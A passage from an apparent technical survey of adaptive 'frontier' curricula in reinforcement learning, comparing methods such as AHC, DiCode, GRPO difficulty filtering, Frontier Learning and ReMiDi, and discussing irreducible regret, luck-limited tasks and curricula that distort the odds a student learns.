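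Control over the start and the rules mattered more. Nearly all of the gain disappeared when the model could set a goal but not help the student toward it. The same happened when the model generated levels without any information about the student. But that version also had no parent level to build on, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of the student's results from the value of the parent level.

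### The same game without a language model

If the benefit comes mainly from useful starting points, a simpler program might be able to supply them. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, replaced DiCode's language model with rules written for Craftax. Their method (AHC) lists 147 basic practice tasks, each aimed at one achievement. Training consists of 151 sessions:

1. At the end of a session, the teacher records the state of each of the 1,024 games in progress, including the floor, the monsters killed, the materials and the tools. This is the harvest.
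2. It combines these records with new random worlds, so the student can begin practice on a floor it once reached, with the equipment it had there.
3. It chooses up to 15 tasks, giving priority to eligible ones that the student has never practised. A mixture of score rank (70%) and staleness (30%) decides the rest.
4. It adds the ordinary game, the anchor, with about a fifth of the practice.
5. Some tasks begin with gentler rules, such as weaker monsters. The rules become stricter once the student succeeds about 85% of the time, and ease again if success drops below 40%.

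The score multiplies learnability by the value of what the skill leads to:

p(1−p) · Σ v(1−q)

The sum covers the target achievement and everything that depends on it. For each one, v is its point value and q is the student's success rate on it in the ordinary game.

Suppose the student reaches the mines in 30% of practice attempts but only 5% of ordinary games, and has never earned any of three achievements available there, each worth 3 points. Counting only those three and entry to the mines, the sum is 3 × 0.95 + 9 = 11.85, and the score is 0.21 × 11.85, or about 2.5. A diamond sword that the student makes in half of its practice attempts, but almost never in ordinary games, would rank above the mines on learnability alone, but it scores only about 0.75 if nothing depends on it.

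Pappalardo and colleagues got such dependencies from a language model. They found only modest gains for an ordinary student across all 256 of their Craftax goals, and larger gains for a student that could use behaviours it had already learned as single actions.

AHC came close to DiCode's results. The table puts the two studies together:

| Training | Runs | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game, DiCode study | 8 | 41.59 |
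| Ordinary game, AHC study | 3 | 41.91 |
| DiCode, 30B model | 5 | 44.38 |
| DiCode, 80B model | 5 | 45.88 |
| AHC, second set of runs | 3 | 46.08 |
| AHC, main runs | 3 | 46.70 |
| DiCode, 235B model | 8 | 48.55 |

The studies trained the same type of student for about 2 billion steps, and their results for the ordinary game nearly agree. That makes the comparison more credible, though their software and test procedures differed. In the AHC study, the gain over the ordinary game was 4.8 points (95% interval 2.7 to 6.9). Halfway through training, the gain was 2.1 points, which could be noise.

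Ordinary training might match AHC if run for longer. Zhu and colleagues cite a public implementation of the same type of student that reached 20.6% of the maximum return after 4 billion steps. That is about 46.6 points, almost exactly AHC's result, so if the two figures are comparable, AHC roughly halves the number of steps needed. At the speed measured in the DiCode study, 4 billion steps of ordinary training would take about 18 hours, while DiCode needs 32 hours for 2 billion.

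It is also unclear which parts of AHC produce its gain. Students averaged 46.10 when the teacher didn't adjust the rules, 46.42 when they didn't start with harvested progress, and 45.14 when both parts were removed. With three runs per version, none of these results is clearly different from the full method's. The version without both parts varied most, from 42.68 to 48.17, so the two parts may make training more reliable, but three runs are too few to establish that.

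Even the version without either part kept the task list, the extra supplies, the eligibility rules and the score. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a teacher that draws uniformly from the same list of assisted tasks, which could show whether the score contributes anything. In the robot experiments, random sampling of easier terrain accounted for most of the apparent benefit of adaptation, and the same could be true here.

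### Twenty-seven skills the student could not practise

AHC grew out of a failed attempt to improve DiCode. Zhu and colleagues were running DiCode with a 14-billion-parameter language model and had added rules to stop it from setting tasks too early. One rule allowed a skill as a target only if the student's success rate on every prerequisite had reached 30% at some point.

In the first five runs under this rule, the student never reached the gnomish mines in more than 20% of episodes. The teacher could therefore set entering the mines as a goal, but not any of the 27 skills that came after it, out of 67 in the game, regardless of their difficulty. In later runs with the same prerequisites, entry peaked at 27.8%, still below the threshold. Another rule barred levels that started on a deep floor unless the student had mastered the steps leading there. In one run with both rules, none of the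 25 levels about gnome warriors started in the mines or below.

The average return gave no sign of this. These are the results over the last part of training, from three runs with the added rules and three without:

| | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 43.9 | 44.0 |
| Enters the mines | 19.1% | 9.6% |
| Defeats a gnome warrior | 15.1% | 1.6% |
| Defeats a gnome archer | 9.0% | 0.1% |
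| Eats a bat | 14.1% | 0.5% |

Each of these four achievements is worth 3 points, so the lower rates should reduce the return by about 1.4 points in total. Runs of the same method differed by about that much, and the students trained with the rules made up the points elsewhere. The researchers picked these four skills after looking at the results, which exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Still, every run without the rules did better on all four than every run with them.

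Removing only the rule about starting floors restored the skills in all three runs and raised the average return by 1.5 points. After the change, 32 of 33 warrior levels in one run started in the mines or below. Zhu and colleagues also restored the skills in all three runs by randomly rewiring the list of prerequisites. The wrong list worked better than the right one for this student, presumably because it no longer placed the same skills behind the mines.

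The method made the bottleneck worse by allowing only levels that the student solved at least half the time to become parents. Of the levels the student passed in their first round of training, 58% later became eligible, compared with 7.5% of those it failed. A hard level therefore had little chance of leading to others, even if the student would have solved it with more practice.

AHC still has thresholds, but they are lower. A floor opens for practice once the student reaches the one above it in about 1% of ordinary games, and a tool or piece of equipment counts as available at 10%. Students with similar average returns can differ greatly in skill. In the second set of AHC runs, two students had returns within 0.1 points of each other, but one defeated gnome warriors in 1.8% of episodes and the other never did. The third defeated them in 25% of episodes, and its return was only about 2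 points higher. No student in any AHC run earned any of the nine achievements worth 8 points, most of which are on the deepest floors.

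## Do frontier curricula help when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

Frontier curricula have helped language models most when the teacher could produce new problems as the model improved. Choosing among a fixed set of problems has usually helped much less.

In these experiments, the student is a language model already trained on a large body of text, and each task is a problem whose answer a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

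### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

PPO compares each attempt with the return that a value function predicts, which for a language model usually means training a second network. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of the DeepSeekMath project in 2024, does without that network. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

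where rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with the same kind of limit on each update as in PPO.

If 2 of 8 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The problem then contributes no gradient, which is known only after the model has written all eight answers.

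For a problem with solve rate p, a group of n answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ

With eight answers per group, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is 99% at a solve rate of 50%, but only 34% at 5% or 95%. Groups of 32 would raise the 34% to 81%, but would require generating four times as many answers. As the model improves, more of its groups contain only right answers, so it learns less from a fixed set of problems.

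### Filtering out the groups that teach nothing

The simplest remedy is online difficulty filtering, in which the current model attempts a batch of problems and trains only on those with a middling solve rate. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae et al., 2026) gives a theoretical argument for this. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) cites online filtering among the methods that use data more efficiently than unfiltered training.

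Improving data efficiency doesn't necessarily save computation, because the model has to answer a problem before the teacher can reject it, and generating answers usually takes most of the computation. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the computation used in training by the number of answers generated. Suppose the model writes eight answers to each problem, and a quarter of problems get a mix of right and wrong answers. An ordinary batch of 64 problems then has 16 useful ones and takes 512 answers. To fill the batch with 64 useful problems, the model must try 256, which takes 2,048 answers. Each update is better, but the same number of answers produces only a quarter as many updates.

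*Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without a filter on dice problems, using an equal number of answers. The filter, taken from the training system DAPO, discards every group whose answers are all right or all wrong. After 256,000 answers, the filtered models solved 25.4% of the test problems on average, while models trained without the filter, on a fixed set of levels drawn uniformly, solved 31.9%. There were four runs of each, and the filtered runs varied a lot. On this one task, the better updates from filtering did not make up for there being fewer of them.

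Filtering questions once, before training, takes less computation than filtering them repeatedly. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this for open-ended questions, where a second language model graded each answer against a list of criteria. It kept only questions that the starting model passed between 20% and 50% of the time. The trained model gained 5.5 points on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a test of response quality, but the method also rewrote the questions and generated the criteria, so the result doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

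A one-off filter goes out of date because solve rates change during training. Li and colleagues followed 1,495 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, through a run of ordinary GRPO. The average solve rate rose from 66% to 80%. Of the problems that began at medium difficulty, with a solve rate between 37.5% and 62.5%, only 21% were still in that range at the end, and about two thirds of the problems in the range by then had started outside it. The ranking of problems from easy to hard changed much less, with a correlation of 0.81 between the first and last rankings. An old ranking is therefore a poor guide to which problems are at the frontier now, though it still orders them by difficulty fairly well.

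### Making new problems as well as choosing them

Faro and colleagues published Frontier Learning in September 2026. It brings ACCEL's approach of editing stored levels to language models. A level here is one setting of a program that writes problems. For the dice task, DICE, a level fixes the number of dice and the number of faces, and the program can then write any number of problems that ask for the exact probability of some outcome. Training works like this:

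1. The teacher fills a buffer with eight levels spread across the range of settings.
2. At each step it picks four levels from the buffer, favouring those with high priority.
3. Each pick has a 30% chance of giving way to a random new level.
4. The teacher may also change one setting of a level that came from the buffer. The chance is 40% if the model solves between 5% and 95% of its problems, 25% if it solves more, and 2% if it solves fewer.
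5. The program writes 16 problems for each level, the model answers each problem eight times, and GRPO updates the model.
6. The same answers update the levels' scores. New levels join the buffer, and once it holds 100, each newcomer replaces the level with the lowest priority.

Unlike in Sampling for Learnability, measuring solve rates adds no cost, since GRPO needs the eight answers anyway.

For a problem that the model answers correctly s times out of n, the score is 1 − s/n if s is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Faro and colleagues call it regret. In words, it is "solved at least once" minus the solve rate. Its expected value is

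1 − (1−p)ⁿ − p

which is also what PAIRED's regret estimate comes to when its two students are equally good and the antagonist makes n attempts. To find the peak, set the slope to zero:

n(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1

With eight answers, the score is highest when 1−p = 8^(−1/7) ≈ 0.743, which is a solve rate of about 26%, whereas learnability is highest at 50%.

| Solve rate | Chance of a mixed group of 8 | Learnability | Expected Frontier Learning score |
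|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 34% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 26% | 91% | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 90% | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 34% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Learnability is the same for a problem solved 5% of the time as for one solved 95% of the time, whereas the Frontier Learning score is almost six times as high for the harder problem. Faro and colleagues also changed GRPO to suit hard problems. GRPO normally divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which gives a group with one right answer in eight about two thirds of the total weight of an evenly split group. They divide by the average absolute deviation instead, so every group with both right and wrong answers has the same total weight.

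A level's score is the average of its recent problems' scores, which matters when a level mixes trivial problems with impossible ones. If the model always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest, every problem scores zero and so does the level, even though its overall solve rate of 25% looks close to ideal.

A level's priority is its score plus 0.05 for every step since the teacher last used the level. With 100 levels and at most four picks per step, the average wait is at least 25 steps, which adds at least 1.25, while the score can't exceed 0.875. Once the buffer is full, the order of practice should therefore depend more on waiting time than on the score, and the score probably matters most in deciding which levels to drop. In a test on another task, removing the waiting term barely changed the result (38.8% against 39.2%).

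### Results on five kinds of problem

The researchers tested each model on held-out levels of the task it was trained on. In Countdown the model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers, and in Largest Island it has to find the largest connected patch in a grid. The figures are average accuracies over four runs. "By score" means a version of PLR that uses the Frontier Learning score on a fixed pool of levels.

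| Task | Updates | Fresh random levels | Fixed pool, uniform | Fixed pool, by score | Frontier Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (Qwen3, 4B) | 200 | 44.7% | 44.2% | 44.3% | 50.9% |
| Countdown (Llama 3.2, 3B) | 200 | 33.8% | 25.3% | 29.0% | 39.2% |
| Sokoban | 200 | 37.6% | 39.5% | 41.1% | 45.2% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 200 | 31.0% | 28.0% | 27.5% | 34.7% |
| Largest Island | 500 | 45.2% | 45.3% | 52.0% | 73.7% |
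| DICE | 500 | 23.4% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 71.8% |

Frontier Learning came first every time. Its leads of about four points in Sokoban and decimal arithmetic could be due to chance, given four runs, but its leads in Largest Island and DICE are far too large for that. The strongest rival on DICE, SEC, which favours levels with large advantages, reached 33.3%.

On a fixed pool, selecting levels by the same score gained little over uniform sampling, except perhaps in Largest Island and in Countdown with the Llama model. But the listed settings give only eight starting levels, so these methods were apparently choosing four of eight at each step, which leaves little room for a better score to help. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that a fixed pool of eight runs out of useful levels, but weaker evidence against selecting from a large fixed pool.

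On DICE, Frontier Learning learned faster and was still improving towards the end of training, while the other methods stopped improving after 100 to 200 updates. It reached 72.6% on problems with four dice and 20.7% on those with five, whereas none of the standard methods got above 5.5% on either. Trying other learning rates never brought SEC or uniform sampling above about 35%.

Extra computing time did not produce the gap either. A Frontier Learning run on DICE took 27.8 hours, compared with 18.7 for PLR, because harder problems led the model to write longer answers. But the Frontier Learning run had already reached 68.0% after 18.7 hours.

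Faro and colleagues also took the method apart on DICE:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform choice, random new levels | 30.8% |
| Choice by score, random new levels | 33.5% |
| Uniform choice, edited levels | 47.1% |
| Choice by score, edited levels | 62.5% |
| Uniform choice, random and edited levels | 36.9% |
| Choice by score, random and edited levels (full method) | 71.8% |

The gains depended on editing existing levels. Random new levels alone added almost nothing, presumably because few fell near the model's limit, whereas a small change to a level that the model half solves usually gives another near that limit. Choosing levels by score instead of uniformly added 15 points with edited levels only, and 35 when the method also drew random levels. Part of this gain may come from a second difference, since the uniform versions edited every level at the same rate and the others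 edited mostly levels of middling difficulty. Both changes use the model's results, so adapting to the model clearly mattered here. The uniform version with edits also varied widely from run to run.

All of this concerns new levels of the task the model had practised. Skill at dice problems may not carry over to other mathematics.

### Fixed orders from easy to hard

A null result in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, March 2026) seems to contradict these gains. They trained models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on problems whose difficulty they could set exactly. Two of their three datasets were arithmetic word problems, and the third was a logic puzzle about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They trained on the easier difficulties and tested mainly on harder ones. In the first arithmetic dataset, for example, training problems took one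 to five steps of reasoning and the harder test problems took six to eighteen.

They compared uniform sampling with four schedules. Two of these ran from easy to hard and two from hard to easy, either one difficulty at a time or over a gradually widening range. Every schedule had the same number of updates. None was consistently better than uniform sampling, with GRPO or with training on worked solutions. These are the accuracies of the smallest Llama model on the second arithmetic dataset, where difficulty is the number of quantities to combine:

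| Training | 10 quantities (hardest in training) | 16 or more (not in training) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0% |
| GRPO, uniform sampling | 94% | 53% |
| GRPO, easy to hard | 94% | 52% |

GRPO had a very large effect here, and it was the same whatever order the problems came in. The starting model already solved 59% of problems with six quantities or fewer, so uniform sampling gave it plenty to learn from at the start, and what it learned evidently carried over to harder problems. This looks like the implicit curriculum that Cobbe and colleagues suspected in Procgen.

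A fixed order changes when the model meets each difficulty but has little effect on how much it practices each one, whereas an adaptive sampler changes the amount of practice. If a student has already mastered 700 of a thousand levels, sorting the levels from easy to hard doesn't remove those 700. Mordig and colleagues say that they tested neither adaptive curricula nor the speed of learning. But their result does count against the popular idea that a model needs the basics first, because the hard-to-easy schedules didn't do badly.

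### How hard should the problems get?

The October 2026 study by Li and colleagues kept the problems fixed and varied which ones the model could learn from. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model wrote eight answers to each GSM8K problem, and the problem counted towards the update only if the number of right answers fell within a chosen band. One version kept the band at 3–5 right answers throughout. A staged version started at 5–7 and moved down through 4–6, 3–5, 2–4 and 1–3. It moved to the next band when accuracy on a separate set of problems from the current band stopped improving, and each new stage started from the best saved model.

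| Training | Test accuracy, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.6444 |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 0.6522 |
| Held at 3–5 right out of 8 | 0.6449 |
| Staged, at 2–4 right out of 8 | 0.6591 |
| Staged, after 100 more updates at 1–3 right out of 8 | 0.6405 |

The model scored 0.6141 before training. Holding it at medium difficulty, where almost every group is mixed, gave practically the same final accuracy as ordinary GRPO, so a strong gradient on every update did not lead to a better model. Only 18% of the tracked problems were in the medium band at the start of ordinary training and 11% at the end, so a model held there probably had to answer several problems for each one it learned from.

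Moving to moderately harder problems added 1.4 points over staying at medium difficulty, or about 19 more right answers on the 1,319 test questions, and all three runs showed a gain. The advantage over the fixed easy-to-hard order was smaller, at three and five questions in two of the three runs.

The comparison was, if anything, unfair to the staged version. Li and colleagues picked the best test score from any point in each run for the first three rows of the table, but chose the staged model without looking at the test. The staged version also had 640 fewer training problems. But it differs from the others in several ways, including the restarts from saved models, so the gain may not come entirely from the harder problems.

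Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.2 points at the end of all three staged runs. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the last band was too hard, but training beyond a peak seems to hurt this model even when the difficulty doesn't change. One of the runs held at medium difficulty lost 2.4 points within 100 updates of its peak. In two of the staged runs, accuracy on the separate problems had already fallen by more than eight points while the model was still training on problems with two to four right answers, though the restart then discarded those updates. A run that continued in the same band, with its test scores reported, would have shown how much the harder problems contributed to the final drop.

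These results fit Frontier Learning's preference for a solve rate of about 26%, which is within the best of the five bands. But the differences are small, and the results come from one small model and one set of problems.

### What the proofs show

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that choosing problems by the model's own results can cut the cost of training. They adapt boosting, a classic way of combining many mediocre predictors into a good one:

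1. Train a model until it is right on about three quarters of a sample of problems.
2. Check the models trained so far on further problems, and build the next sample mostly from those they get wrong.
3. Train another model on that sample, and repeat.
4. Answer new problems by a vote among all the models.

The learning material comes from a fixed reference model, whose answers a program checks. Let 1/C be the lowest probability, over all problems, that the reference model produces the correct reasoning. Finding one correct solution can then take about C attempts. Let ε be the error rate that the trainer will accept, and d a measure of how complex the models are. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of answers the method must generate is

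- d · C/ε without a curriculum
- d · (C + 1/ε) with one.

If C is 1,000 and ε is 1%, these come to 100,000d and 1,100d, a saving of about 99%. The method needs C attempts only for the small samples it trains on, and for other problems it only checks whether its current models are right. A similar result holds for learning from a teacher's worked solutions, where the number needed falls from roughly d/ε to roughly d.

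Both procedures reach the same accuracy, so the theorem concerns the resources needed for training, not the quality of the final model. It assumes that some model of the chosen type gets every problem right, that the checker never makes mistakes, that each problem has one right answer, and that the reference model has some chance of solving every problem. The last assumption rules out impossible problems, so the method can safely concentrate on failures, which brings it closer to regret than to learnability. The theorem covers training in separate rounds, not the continuous updates of GRPO. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), a sequel, studies learners that break long problems into shorter ones of their own.

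A second proof, in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), concerns problems that the model almost never solves. It starts from the condition that a series of stages helps if the stages together take fewer attempts than the final task attempted directly. Suppose a model solves a task once in a million attempts. If six stages lead to it, and each takes about ten attempts once the model has mastered the one before, the whole series takes about 60 attempts.

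They then show that such stages exist for a simplified language model. Each solution is a chain of k choices followed by a decision to stop, and the untrained model picks at random among about d options at each step (d is now the number of options). The checker tests only the final answer, which may be right by luck. Learning the first choice requires detecting that the right option leads to slightly more reward than the wrong ones. The difference is only about 1/dᵏ⁺¹, because the first choice matters only if every later choice is also right. Detecting a gap of size g takes about 1/g² samples, so direct training needs at least about d²ᵏ⁺² samples.

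One curriculum asks for only the first step, then the first two, and so on. The other supplies most of the solution and gradually removes the hints. With k choices among d options, the gap at each stage is about 1/d, which takes about d² samples to detect, so all the stages together need about (k+1)d² samples. In a simulation with d = 8 and k = 3, the model had to discover which three of eight binary digits determined the answer. Both curricula succeeded with 76 samples, while direct training needed about 1.6 million.

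Much of this advantage comes from extra information. The first curriculum needs a checker for intermediate results, and the second needs correct partial solutions. Direct training uses neither. The stages are also fixed in advance, so the proof doesn't cover adaptive sampling. The simplified model can already carry out each step and only has to learn which one comes next. Bu and colleagues point out that methods that compare samples can be more efficient than direct training on some of these tasks.

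Within those limits, the proof suggests that easier problems should matter most when the model has almost no chance of solving the target and would otherwise have no easier version to practise. Neither condition held for Mordig and colleagues' models. Even the smallest Llama model solved 4% of the hardest training problems in the second arithmetic dataset before training, and uniform sampling gave it easier ones throughout.

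## When does a frontier curriculum stop teaching or teach the wrong thing?

A frontier curriculum stops teaching when it keeps giving high scores to tasks where the student has nothing left to learn. It teaches the wrong thing when it changes how often a hidden fact takes each value, because the student then learns odds that won't hold after training. Researchers have shown both effects mainly in environments built to produce them, although luck also limits solve rates in large games such as Minecraft.

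### Regret that no policy can remove

Some scores favour mastered levels because they estimate regret badly, but even exact regret can mislead a teacher. The main example from Beukman and colleagues mixes ordinary mazes with T-mazes, corridors that end in a junction with the goal hidden on the left or the right. The episode ends when the student turns, with a reward of 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. A policy given the goal's location would earn 1 every time. The student can only guess, which earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1. In an ordinary maze the reward is at most 0.9, so regret can't exceed 0.9 even if the student always fails.

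At equilibrium, a teacher that maximises regret assigns each of the two T-mazes half the time and never assigns an ordinary maze. The minimax guarantee still holds, but it is of little use here because a policy that solves every ordinary maze and a policy that solves none both have a worst-case regret of 1.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) splits the average regret over a set of levels into a part that a better policy could remove and a part that no policy could. Suppose the goal is on the left in 80% of T-mazes, and a correct turn earns 1 while a wrong turn earns −1. Always turning left earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and no policy does better, so a regret of 0.4 is irreducible. A student that turns each way half the time has a regret of 1, of which it could remove 0.6. After it learns to always turn left, a curriculum that selects levels by regret still favours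 these mazes because of the remaining 0.4, although more practice can't reduce it.

*Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that hidden information leaves irreducible regret only when it changes which action is best. For example, a student that can't see the colour of the goal loses nothing if it should walk there whatever the colour.

### ReMiDi: solve the worst levels, then move on

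Beukman and colleagues keep the minimax guarantee but add a rule for choosing among the policies that satisfy it. Student and teacher first play the ordinary regret game to equilibrium. The method then fixes the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the teacher chose. They play again on the remaining levels, where the student may change only what it does in other situations, and repeat this until the teacher has used every level. Each new game can lower the worst regret on the remaining levels but never raise it, because the student can always keep its existing behaviour.

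Beukman and colleagues use a bet to explain why the earlier behaviour is held fixed. The student receives a signal about which of two levels it is in, which is right 99% of the time, and then stakes $100 on the answer. Trusting the signal earns $98 on average, for a regret of 2. But if the student applies the minimax rule again after receiving the signal, it has to guard against both levels, so it bets at random and its regret rises to 100.

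Their algorithm, Refining Minimax Regret Distributions (ReMiDi), approximates this with several replay buffers. In the maze experiments, it started a new buffer after every 1,000 rounds of robust PLR, up to a total of four. Each new buffer excludes any level that looks the same to the student, from start to finish, as a level in an earlier buffer. The student's single network trains only on the parts of an episode that it could distinguish from those earlier levels.

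Both ReMiDi and robust PLR used the true regret, or a close substitute, in the experiments, with ten runs per method. When half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes, robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on held-out ordinary mazes. ReMiDi moved on from the T-mazes after its first buffer and did better. When half of the levels instead blanked out the student's entire view, robust PLR trained almost entirely on those, yet its students still solved many of the test mazes. A teacher stuck on irreducible regret therefore doesn't always prevent useful learning.

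A game with 64 levers shows the problem most clearly. One lever is correct, and on some levels the student can see which. The student earns 1 for the correct lever and −1 for a wrong one if the answer is visible, or 10 and −10 if it is hidden. Guessing on a hidden level earns about −9.7 on average, for a regret of about 19.7, while regret on a visible level can't exceed 2. Students trained with ReMiDi and with robust PLR both found the right hidden lever about once in 64 attempts, which is the best possible rate. On visible levels, ReMiDi's students were always right, while robust PLR's did badly because they had hardly practised reading the answer.

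Beukman and colleagues also trained four simulated robots. Some levels asked the robot to walk despite disturbances to its joints, and others asked it to guess an unseen action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. These are the average returns for walking without disturbances:

| Robot | Robust PLR | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

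These gaps are large, but the only other methods in the comparison were robust PLR and a teacher that looks for low returns. Uniform sampling, which was not included, might also have done well, because half of its practice in the maze experiments would have been on ordinary levels.

ReMiDi also requires information about which sequences of observations are possible on earlier levels. The researchers could compute this exactly in their environments, but other environments would require a model trained to estimate it. In theory, the method may need as many games as there are levels, and each game has to reach an equilibrium, which is not guaranteed.

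Beukman and colleagues designed all of these environments to contain irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that existing methods only estimate regret, so they expect the problem to grow as the estimates improve. But even a rough estimate can be enough to cause it. Once a student has guessed correctly in a T-maze, its highest return there is 1 and its expected return is 0, so MaxMC gives the maze a score of 1. The newer estimate from Mead and colleagues would also stay high, because half of all guesses end a point below what the student expected.

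### Tasks decided by luck

If one T-maze always has its goal on the left and another always has it on the right, a student that always turns left solves the first every time and never solves the second. Both mazes then have a learnability of zero, so a teacher using that score would drop them. But if a coin toss decides each attempt, the solve rate stays at 50% whatever the student does. Learnability then stays at its maximum of 0.25, and the teacher would not drop the level.

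True regret on a coin-flip task is zero, because even the best policy succeeds only half the time. But Monette and colleagues count randomness among the causes of irreducible regret. Their example is a level where the return can't rise above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves a regret of 0.3. That is correct if a policy that knew some hidden fact could earn 1, but if luck limits every policy to 0.7, the regret is zero.

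Value error also stays high, at 0.5. Learning progress does fall to zero, apart from measurement noise.

Suppose a student has ten tasks. It solves eight of them 99% of the time. Its solve rate on the ninth has just risen from 10% to 20%, and the tenth is a coin flip. If the teacher assigns practice in proportion to the score, the shares are:

| Score | Task being learned | Coin flip | Eight mastered tasks |
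|---|---|---|---|
| Learnability | 33% | 51% | 16% |
| Value error | 33% | 51% | 16% |
| MaxMC | 58% | 36% | 6% |
| Absolute learning progress, measured exactly | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, from 100 episodes per measurement | 42% | 23% | 35% |
| The same, from 10 episodes per measurement | 31% | 38% | 31% |

A teacher that chooses tasks by learnability gives half of all practice to the coin flip, the one task that can't teach the student anything. Choosing by learning progress is better only if the teacher measures that progress carefully. With ten episodes per measurement, a teacher using learning progress gives the coin flip more practice than the task the student is learning.

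Methods that favour the top scores more strongly would do worse. PLR, with the temperature of 0.1 used for the Procgen games, would give the coin flip more than 99% of the practice it assigns by score. Sampling for Learnability, the method from *No Regrets*, kept the 100 highest-scoring of 5,000 random levels in its robot experiments, so coin flips could fill the whole buffer if they made up 2% of random levels.

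A milder case comes from a large experiment in Minecraft, where luck caps the solve rate for jungle planks at 20%. Kanitscheider and colleagues used learning progress in that experiment, so we can only predict that learnability would have wasted practice on this task.

### Equal solve rates, unequal progress

A model can stop improving on a task for reasons other than luck, and the task's current solve rate won't show this. In *Beyond Solvability*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tracked a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on 2,048 maths problems over 20 passes of GRPO training. Among problems with similar starting solve rates, the model improved steadily on some and stayed flat or got worse on others. The pattern for each problem was largely the same in separate training runs, so it wasn't just noise.

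They then tested whether the difference matters for training. They grouped problems by starting solve rate, split each group by how much the rate rose during training, and trained a separate model on each half. In the middle group of maths problems, both halves started at a solve rate of 16.6%. The model trained on the half that had improved more reached 39.1% on six maths benchmarks, and the other model reached 36.1%. Training on the half that had improved more also gave better results in the other two maths groups and in all three groups of logic puzzles, though each result averages only two runs.

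Zhou and colleagues' remedy, TrajVal, measures progress before the main training begins. It trains a copy of the model briefly on a small sample of problems, tests the original and the copy on the whole set, and scores each problem by

(1 − before) × max(0, after − before)

where "before" and "after" are the two solve rates. They call this learnability, although it is closer to learning progress than to p(1−p). It raised peak accuracy over uniform sampling by between 0.8 and 2.1 points in four tests, two in maths and two in logic.

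Most of that gain may not come from measuring progress. With the smaller model, a version that used only the starting solve rate gained 1.2 of the 1.4 points in maths and all of the 0.8 points in logic. The study also doesn't show why some problems stay flat. A maths problem has a fixed answer, so the only randomness is in how the model samples its answers, and in many cases lack of ability seems a more likely cause than bad luck.

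### Learning the wrong odds

A curriculum changes how often the student meets each situation. This does no harm if the student can tell which situation it is in, because it can learn the right response to each. If it can't, it has to act on how likely each situation is, and it learns those probabilities from the curriculum, which has changed them.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a small game. The student passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one of them earns a reward, and nothing in the room indicates which. The apple is correct 70% of the time, with a reward of 3, and the banana is correct 30% of the time, with a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana earns 3.0 on average, more than the 2.1 from always choosing the apple.

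That ranking reverses once the apple is correct more than 10/13 of the time, or about 77%. If a curriculum raises the share of apple levels to 80%, eating the apple earns 2.4 on average in training and eating the banana earns 2.0. A student that learns to eat the apple will earn 0.9 less per episode than if it ate the banana when the true odds return.

A teacher that maximises regret has a reason to shift the odds. If the student always eats the banana, its regret is 3 on apple levels and 0 on banana levels, so the teacher assigns apple levels. If the student switches to the apple, its regret is 10 on banana levels, so the teacher assigns those instead. In the experiment, robust PLR's share of apple levels swung widely. Even at equilibrium, the student would eat the apple 3/13 of the time, which earns about 2.8 under the true odds. ReMiDi wouldn't correct this, because it preserves the minimax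 policy on the levels with the highest regret.

The simplest fix is to let the curriculum choose the rooms but always draw the correct fruit at its true odds. Over ten runs of 200 million steps, uniform sampling levelled off at an average return of about 1.0, and robust PLR did worst. Robust PLR with the true odds restored did best, and its students learned to choose the banana whenever they reached the end. The benefit was smaller when the true odds were further from 77%, the point at which the better choice reverses, because the curriculum then had to distort the odds more to reverse it.

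### SAMPLR: practise on ice, learn the true odds

Restoring the true odds for every level also prevents the teacher from assigning extra practice on rare dangers. Jiang and colleagues give the example of black ice, which a driver can't see. Ice is rare, so a student trained at the true odds gets little practice at handling it, but a student trained on many icy roads might drive too slowly everywhere.

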